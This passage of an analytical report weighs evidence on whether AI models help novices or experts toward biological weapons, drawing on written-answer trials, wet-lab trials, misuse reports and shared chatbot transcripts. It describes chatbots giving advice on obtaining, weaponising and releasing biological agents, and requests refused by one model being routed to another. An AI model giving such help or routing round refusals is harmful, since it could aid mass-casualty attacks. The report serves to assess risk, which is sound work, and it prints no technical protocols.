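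On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the virologists' average of about 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

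The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, while the experts they were compared with had 15 to 30. The result shows that AI can bring a novice's written answers up to the level of a hurried expert's, which is remarkable, but experts given 90 minutes might have done better. Most of the written answers also came from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so a wider group of novices might gain less.

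AI did not help on one task, a long virology planning exercise. Participants without AI averaged 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the main advantage of AI, which was finding the paper. If they are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding and selecting sources. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

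Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices with AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that every trial also test the model alone, because this shows whether people add anything to the model's answers or merely pass them on. Many of the novices here would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A trial with untrained users can therefore underestimate what a more skilful user would get from the same model.

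People improved on the models most clearly on a very hard general exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That may not be a real improvement, because a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

With AI, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy justified. Participants who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test may set back someone following a plan by months.

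Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used language models to look for such signs in participants' written notes, and anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having no difficulty. The same method found refusals by a model in the notes of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, even though they had no model to use.

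### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic has run the longest published series of paper trials. In one trial, reported in 2025, groups of eight to ten contractors wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the contractors had up to two days and that those given AI used a model without safeguards. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

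In later trials, people with doctoral training had to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task. Deloitte designed the rubric, which includes 18 possible fatal errors. Before the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it would consider it an important signal if people with the model scored on average more than twice as high as the internet-only group or made fewer than 4.5 fatal errors per protocol. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8% of the marks, 1.97 times the internet-only group's score, and 5.8 fatal errors per protocol.

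Both results fell short of Anthropic's thresholds, but the ratio only just did. The trial had ten people with the model and 11 with only the internet. If one person in the internet-only group had scored about six percentage points lower, the ratio would have passed two. Dividing by the internet-only average from Anthropic's earlier two-day trial would have given a ratio of about 2.4. That comparison would have been unfair, since those people had half the time, but it shows how much a ratio depends on the scores of people who didn't use the model.

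In April 2026, Anthropic compared 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview, ten using Claude Opus 4.6 and six using only the internet. It also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times. The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, the model alone averaged 4.0, and the biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Even the best protocols contained two fatal errors. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than an earlier group using Opus 4.5, but the earlier group had four days instead of three, and with so few people, chance may explain the rest of the difference.

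An average of 4.3 would have crossed the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using a threshold of 1.8, which it justified by noting that the task follows a published method. A strict threshold makes sense when one fatal error is enough to ruin a protocol. But a threshold that becomes harder to reach as models approach it is less reassuring than a fixed one, and the raw counts are a better guide to progress.

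The average scores for this trial are less certain. One reported pair of averages is 64% with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, the online summary, puts the internet-only average at 27%, which would make the ratio 2.4. The system card's text gives the error counts but not these averages, so the error counts are safer to quote.

Anthropic's later trials are harder to read as measurements of uplift. Its Mythos 5 card describes five teams that planned catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The card mentions no comparison group for biology that used only the internet. Without one, the trial can't show how much of the plans' quality came from the model.

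The same card reports a more worrying result from an exercise with a beneficial aim, in which pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the general biologists would do at least this well by luck one time in five, so the result doesn't show that they were better than the specialists. But it is evidence against specialists having a large advantage once everyone has the model. When Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

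### Ratios, points and pass marks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used AI as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI grades protocols on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means that something essential is missing.

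Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 5% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 20% of the AI group did, or four times the share. If 40% of the internet-only group did, it would mean about 76% with AI, less than twice the share. AISI's report gives the ratio without the two percentages, so readers can't work out how much more likely people with AI were to write a feasible protocol.

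Zhang and colleagues' overall result illustrates the same point with real numbers. The middle column of the table shows their result, rounded to 5% and 17%. The last column shows an invented trial in which AI adds the same 12 points to a higher starting score.

| Way of reporting the result | From 5% to 17% | From 50% to 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 points | 12 points |
| Ratio of scores | 3.4 | 1.2 |
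| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Fall in wrong answers | 13% | 24% |
| Who passes at 60%? | Neither group | Only the AI group |

A press release about the middle column could truthfully say that AI more than tripled scores, and a sceptic could reply that people with AI still got 83% of the answers wrong. The invented result shows a much smaller relative gain, but it is the one in which AI takes people past the pass mark. If the pass mark stood for the least knowledge that could do harm, the invented result would be the more dangerous one.

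Ratios are especially unstable when the comparison group scores close to zero. If that group scores 1% and the AI group scores 5%, the ratio is five, but if the comparison group scored 3%, the ratio would be less than two. A trial should therefore report both scores, the difference between them, and the share of people in each group who reached a level that matters. Most published trials report only some of these.

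### When a better plan is still a bad plan

In Anthropic's protocol trials, any one of the 18 fatal errors would guarantee failure. A protocol with four of them scores higher than one with nine, but if people followed the protocols exactly as written, both would fail and the improvement would add no danger. It might even reduce the danger, by giving someone the confidence to spend a year on a plan that cannot work. A ratio of average scores can therefore be large and statistically significant even if neither group produced a workable plan.

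The average number of errors can fall steadily for a long time before any workable plans appear, and workable plans can then appear quickly. A simplified calculation treats all 18 possible errors as equally likely and independent. People using Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 9.57 fatal errors, and at that rate about one protocol in 850,000 would have none. The share would be about one in 1,100 at the Opus 4.5 average of 5.8, about one in 140 at the Mythos Preview average of 4.3, and one in seven at Anthropic's current threshold of 1.8. Real errors cluster because a careful writer avoids many of them at once, so flawless protocols are more common than this calculation suggests. With only 12 people in the group, a trial could easily produce no flawless protocols even if one writer in 20 could write one.

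Fatal errors in a plan are reassuring only if nobody repairs the plan. Graders mark a document as it stands at the deadline, but an attacker could show it to a second model, ask a better-informed friend, or find the mistake when the work fails and try again. Some fatal errors are easy to fix once noticed. A trained biologist would notice more of them than a novice, so such errors are a weaker barrier for experts. But even a perfect protocol would not remove the barriers in the laboratory, and Anthropic stresses that this particular task is difficult for experts too.

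Anthropic's conclusions have changed as its models have improved. Its Mythos 5 card states that the model can probably help well-resourced expert teams develop a new weapon faster and with a materially higher chance of success, even though no team in its trial produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further, stating that Fable 5, the public version of the same model, could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". These judgements draw on many tests, and no published trial with an internet-only group confirms them for this model. But fatal errors in one trial's plans are evidence about that model, those users and those few days, so the next model needs a new trial.

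## Reading trials in which people do the laboratory work

Few researchers have run wet-lab trials, because each one takes months and requires a staffed laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Active Site published in February 2026, describes earlier public studies as rare and either very small (ten people or fewer) or short. Active Site's trial still appears to be the only large one, so most conclusions about AI and novices in the laboratory depend on it.

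### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then used a program to randomly assign 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group.

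The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. In the last two weeks of the trial, the group could also use GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous questions and answers.

Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. Neither group could email or message anyone for help. Four people in the internet-only group later reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

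From late June to late August 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core series, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which equipment to use and pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

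### Four successes against five

Active Site's main measure, named in advance, was the share of people who completed the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Dividing the AI group's share by the other group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

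The results for the separate tasks slightly favour AI. The ratios in the table come from the paper, and the percentages come from Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
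| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

AI seems to have helped most clearly with growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5% (P = 0.025).

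That second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People dropped out after random assignment, so those who kept coming may differ between the groups, even though nearly equal numbers left each. The test was also one-sided, meaning it checked only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. Active Site also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, because it considered each task a separate skill.

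Still, the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. AI probably helped novices grow cells, but not by much.

In the dispute over tacit knowledge, the internet-only group's result on the same task supports Jia and colleagues' argument that people can learn foundational laboratory skills without years of training. People usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye, but more than half of this group succeeded without a teacher or AI, typically in about six weeks. The task didn't test skills that take longer to learn, such as diagnosing a failure that no document covers, which matter more to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

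### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

Before the trial, the planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The planners assumed that 53% of people without AI would succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. But they assumed that 58.5% would assemble DNA, when only 18% did, and that 42% would produce the virus, when only 12% did. Outside experts and forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed.

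With so few successes, the trial could detect only very large effects. Active Site recalculated the trial's power using the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it about 73% of the time. The trial would have needed roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

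So even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, a null result would still have been the most likely outcome. But the trial is strong evidence against the effect its planners expected. If the true rate had been 40%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore informative, though it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help.

The contrast with paper trials also holds despite these doubts. Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation more than tripled the share of written questions that novices answered correctly. If AI had raised the laboratory completion rate as much, Active Site would probably have detected it.

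Multiplying success rates can also be misleading. Active Site explains the low completion rate by describing the chance of finishing the core sequence as the product of the chances for each task. Participants had to grow cells before attempting the virus, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had finished the sequence. Multiplying the rates for those two tasks gives predicted completion rates of 2.8% for the AI group and 2.2% for the internet-only group. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

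Some novices were much better at the work than others. On the cell-growing task, scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted who would succeed, and AI did not noticeably weaken that link. Security analysts therefore need to know how AI affects the most capable novices, but with nine completions in total, the trial provides very little evidence about them.

### What the researchers planned and what they added later

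Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing their results may unintentionally pick one that makes a chance difference look like a real effect. Registering the analysis beforehand guards against this. Active Site registered its main measure before participants started. It registered a detailed statistical plan later, but before the analysts knew which participants had AI. That plan replaced the original test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

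After the trial ended, Active Site also lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark reliably. The researchers still didn't know who had AI, so they could not have picked a level to favour either group. As a result of the change, 14 people in the AI group passed the task but only ten reached its "milestone", which Active Site had meant as a halfway point, so the milestone is a poor measure of partial progress on this task. On each of the other three tasks with milestones, more people reached the milestone with AI than without, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

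The most quoted estimate from the trial comes from a statistical model that the researchers built afterwards because so few people had finished the core sequence. The model combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It also treats AI's effects on the tasks as related, so that a task with many successes helps to estimate the effect on a task with few.

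For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The interval for the main result, which measures something different, also happens to end at 2.62.

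A best guess of modest help is more reasonable than a best guess of none, because it uses far more of the data than the comparison of four successes with five. But it depends heavily on the easier tasks, since measuring liquids and growing cells accounted for 217 of the two groups' 279 successes across the five tasks. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that help with those tasks is evidence of help with the harder ones.

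The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people in the AI group completed the step. Active Site's plain-language account gives 16 of 17, and the three core tasks alone have 17 steps. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. The result is therefore closer to four comparisons than 22, and those four involve the same people. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

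Some of that lead reflects a greater willingness to start, because the first steps include beginning the task and asking for supplies. In the DNA task, people with AI asked for supplies sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else. AI may therefore have led people to act sooner without making them more likely to be right. People with AI seem to have noticed this, since they came to think between the second week and the eighth that it had helped them less. Over the same period, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

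### How recoding one step changed the reading

The DNA task began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for supplies, and the original analysis counted 56 of their requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to finish the task. Nearly four in five people with a sound plan appeared to have failed at the physical work, which would be strong evidence that hands-on skill was the main barrier.

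In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces at once, including the correct ones, so their requests didn't show that they knew which pieces were correct. According to the notebooks, many of these people then used the wrong pieces.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified each person by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who asked for supplies, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

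The new figures show how far everyone in the AI group got. Seventeen people never asked for supplies, 31 made a wrong choice at the computer, 17 made a workable choice but failed in the laboratory, and 12 finished. Hands-on work was still a serious barrier, since more than half of the people who made a workable choice failed at it. But more people failed because of a wrong choice, and the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice about what to choose.

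The original coding fairly described what people had asked for, but it isn't a reliable measure of what they understood. For any intermediate outcome, it helps to ask how someone could pass without the ability it is supposed to measure.

The 41% figure is probably too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Because the last attempt was coded, someone who started with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having failed at the computer. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, and they acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed anyway.

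The reanalysis was also done after the fact, by people who had a view on the question. SecureBio had published its article against the "tacit knowledge" barrier nine days earlier. Nelly Mak co-wrote both that article and the reanalysis, and Jon Sanders, who also co-wrote the reanalysis, was among the people Active Site thanked for help with the trial. These ties don't make the count of notebooks wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the coding, preferably without knowing who finished the task.

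These figures cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether the models' bad advice left people worse off than a search engine would have. By a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 people who asked for supplies to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group instead of 16%, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. But the people who were misled may also have been less capable in the laboratory, so this estimate is optimistic. Most of them would also have failed at the core sequence, because only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus.

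### What better models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Handling such questions may matter as much as accuracy, because novices often don't know what to ask or which details to mention. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That seems likely for the computer-based part of the work, though it is still a prediction based on tests of the models' advice rather than of people using it.

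Newer models still struggle to choose the right next step, a skill that people need when an experiment goes wrong. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the scientists knew at the time and had to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two in five of the grading criteria. The agents usually interpreted the previous experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

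The low scores partly reflect the grading, which follows the laboratory's own decisions, so an agent with a different but sensible idea would lose marks. A one-sentence hint was also enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that one was needed. If the pattern holds outside these 20 tasks, better models will help experts with hard problems before they help novices.

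Other tests from late 2026 also examine models without people in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. Both are closer to laboratory work than a quiz, but neither can show what a person would do with the model's help.

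As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that compares experts with and without AI, or a large one that gives novices 2026 models. The lack of an expert trial is the more serious gap. Experts already have the hands-on skills that many novices lacked, and they are more likely to catch the kind of mistake that ruined the DNA task. Those strengths could make AI more useful to them or leave it with little to add. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. Trained biologists would find most of these five tasks routine, so an expert trial would need harder ones, which would probably take longer and cost more.

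### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, and could try twice.

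Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in four. After two attempts, the count was four against three. The paper's text mentions only one additional success in the internet-only group on the second attempt, but its results table shows two, which matches the total of three. A laboratory test then detected the protein itself in samples from three people with AI and two without. With five positive results across two equal groups, chance alone would put the AI group ahead half of the time.

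Staff also helped people who got stuck. If the internet-only group got stuck more often, this help would have hidden some of AI's effect. But staff sometimes helped people in the AI group write better prompts, which would have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone working alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and don't claim to have measured the size of any effect. Its observations are more useful than its scores. In an early version, volunteers used a model with video and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Many found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. The red-button problem seemed to go away with the o1 model, but its answers were so long that people lost time searching through them. A novice using AI can therefore have trouble applying a general answer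 to the particular equipment in front of them, which a test of written answers would miss.

The researchers argue that trials like this should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance, because people vary so much and the outcomes are so hard to measure. Description can show how AI helps or hinders people, but not how often. A government or company deciding about a model needs some idea of both, so it would be better to make trials larger and observe them closely than to do only one of these.

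They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, because a task that most people finish without AI leaves little room for improvement. Their own task had this problem. Active Site's core sequence was instead too hard, and a very hard task reveals AI's help only if a good number of people can finish it with AI. Breaking the work into steps that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest, would make both problems less severe.

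### The UK institute's statement

The UK AI Security Institute has reported a more positive result, but in far less detail. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that novices in the institute's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't give the number of participants, the tasks, the success rate or the results for people without AI. The institute said it hoped to make more of this research available.

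The statement doesn't contradict Active Site's result, because novices in that trial succeeded at hard tasks both with and without AI. To show uplift, the institute would need to publish a comparison of the two groups.

The link between using the model more and succeeding is also hard to interpret. People who get further in an experiment have more to ask about, and motivated people may both ask more and work harder. In Active Site's cell-growing task, heavier users did slightly better, but the results were consistent with anything from no link to a strong one.

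Press coverage made the institute's evidence sound stronger than it was. The institute's trial tested protocol writing on paper, but Transformer wrote that the institute "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". The laboratory work was a separate check, in which the institute had some protocols carried out to see whether its grading scale was sound. That check does not show that the novices could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

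### From a trial to an attack

A wet-lab trial measures how often novices succeed and how much AI helps them, and the artificial conditions affect these two results differently. For instance, giving everyone a well-equipped laboratory raises the success rate both with and without AI, but may barely change the difference between the two groups. The table lists the main ways Active Site's trial differed from a real attempt, with rough judgements about the direction of each effect.

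| Condition in the trial | Success rate, compared with a real attempt | Uplift, compared with a real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff supplied the laboratory and materials | Too high | Could be too high or too low |
| Participants did not have to join the tasks together | Too high | Could be too high or too low |
| Participants worked openly | Too high | Could be too high or too low |
| Participants had 156 hours and could not study at home | Too low for a patient attacker | Could be too high or too low |
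| Participants were paid volunteers | Too low for a determined attacker, too high for an erratic one | Unclear |
| The models dated from mid-2025 | Too low for people with current models | Probably too low |
| The models had no safety classifiers | Too high for people whose model blocks their questions | Too high for the same people |

Active Site's trial left out acquiring materials, for good reasons, but the omission shows why it is often unclear whether a trial overstates or understates uplift. If the people AI helps in the laboratory could never have obtained the materials, that help adds no successful attempts. If AI is also good at planning purchases and logistics, the trial misses a second source of uplift. The trial can't distinguish between these cases.

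Leaving out integration inflates the completion rate. Active Site supplied ready-made DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to rely on their own earlier work, and people who had failed to assemble their own DNA could still attempt the task. In a real project, a small flaw in one stage can spoil the next and may go unnoticed until then. Active Site says in its paper that the results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves. The harmless virus was also easier to produce than some that cause disease.

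Because participants worked openly, they had regular hours, safe equipment and outside checks on the DNA they had made, with results within a day. A covert actor would struggle to match these conditions, and might wait weeks to learn that a step had failed or never find out. AI could replace some of that feedback by interpreting results, but it can't produce them.

It is harder to judge how participants' motivation compares with an attacker's. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. An attacker who cares deeply about the outcome might work at it for years, but real attackers are not always so steady. Aum Shinrikyo had money and commitment, and still jumped from one weapons idea to another. A paid student with a fixed timetable may be more disciplined than many of the people the trial is meant to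 represent.

More time would let more people finish, but it could either increase or decrease the uplift. In the cell-growing task, AI's advantage was partly speed, so the internet-only group might have caught up in a longer trial. In the harder tasks, hardly anyone finished within eight weeks, and with a few extra months the AI group's lead in the early steps might have turned into more completions. Active Site could test this by running fewer tasks for longer, which would also raise the success rates and therefore the statistical power.

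The participants were probably more capable than most novices. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale where the general average is 100, and half came from biological fields. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how the average member of the public would perform. It may be a better guide to the people who matter most for security, because someone who tries to make a biological weapon is more likely than a random person to have some scientific background.

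## Using misuse reports, attack records and expert forecasts

No trial can recruit people who mean to cause harm. Companies and police sometimes catch such people using AI, and analysts use forecasts or counts of past attacks to estimate how often attacks will succeed. These sources provide evidence about motive and secrecy, which trials leave out, but none has a comparison group.

### Anthropic's five cases

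Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

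| Research | What Anthropic observed | What Anthropic inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | A blocked request for help with a grant application, for work at a military institute; later, requests to edit the project's write-ups | The project had gone beyond a proposal |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all to its weakest models | Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help; the group probably had the virus |
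| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The findings could help someone weaken such a virus or strengthen one |
| A database of venom molecules | State support, and a stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs | The same tools could yield incapacitating agents |
| Redesigned toxins | Instructions to keep progress reports vague | The reports revealed sensitive information |

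Anthropic can read the conversations and account records behind the middle column, but the last column depends on its judgement, and the estimate of uplift is particularly weak. Anthropic calls the help with bird flu mainly clerical, but it also writes that Claude helped to plan the study and decide which experiments mattered most, which is more than most people mean by clerical. Nobody knows how the researcher would have managed without Claude. Opus 5 probably saved its user days of writing on a grant application, but applying for money is a long way from getting a laboratory result.

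Intent is harder still to establish. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are usually amateurs, because sophisticated actors make their work look beneficial. If so, an honest scientist and a skilled weapons scientist would both produce innocent-looking work, and the conversations alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. A ban doesn't show malicious intent either, since Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve.

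Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts what the cases show. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the United States military also funds research on infectious diseases. Scientists might hide their identity because they work on a weapons programme, or because they want the best tools for their careers. To judge, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from making these checks.

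The cases are better evidence of demand. Trained scientists went to some trouble to use Claude, so they presumably found it useful. This evidence matters because nobody has published a wet-lab trial with experts, but the scientists could have found Claude useful without achieving more with it. The cases provide almost no evidence about novices, because none of these users seems to have been one.

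### What a company cannot see

A company can see what people type into its own service, but not whether anyone carried out the experiment or whether it worked. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform the scientists used sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own computers, probably no company would have seen anything.

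Counts of misuse also depend on how hard a company looks for it. Suppose that 50 people misuse a company's models every year, and that better detection raises the share it catches from 10% to 30%. The company would report five cases one year and 15 the next, even though the amount of misuse hadn't changed. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they are not a sample of typical use. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That total is more useful because it can serve as a denominator, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 35 were worrying, and the search could not have found a lone attacker with no link to those institutions.

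Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for approved users, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it already runs such programmes. But it also admits that its filters didn't block the smallpox-family application and hardly impeded the venom and toxin projects, and a company has little reason to make up failures like these.

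News coverage missed some of this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed. Even Gounder's careful article has a subtitle crediting Anthropic with blocking five chats. Anyone citing a misuse report should check in the original which statements describe conversations and which describe conclusions.

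Police can often establish more about intent than a company can. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, reports that a lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches with AI answers. If the accusation is right, a would-be attacker did turn to AI. But OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information that was already online, so the case provides very little evidence about uplift.

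### Shared transcripts

Most of that article, which the Times published in April 2026, is about a different kind of evidence, chatbot conversations that scientists had given the newspaper. In more than a dozen of them, chatbots described how to obtain biological material, turn it into a weapon and use it in public places. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before release, said the model answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has warned about the misuse of biology for years, supplied several other conversations.

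A transcript shows what a model did once, not how often its safeguards fail. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and testers make 300 of them, about three will succeed, and people will pass those three to a journalist. Relman and Esvelt are also experts, so their transcripts are weak evidence of what a novice could get from a chatbot.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who worked on the 2012 history of the Soviet programme, thought that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because their main problem may be turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. This matters because trials have hardly tested the later stages. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted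 that an amateur could do the laboratory work but also worried about experienced actors.

The companies replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Readers can't judge between the experts and the companies, because the newspaper rightly left out the dangerous details. An expert's impression that a plan is realistic also doesn't show that it would work. In a fairer check, researchers would repeat each request many times on a current model. Experts would then grade the answers alongside material gathered with a search engine, without knowing which was which.

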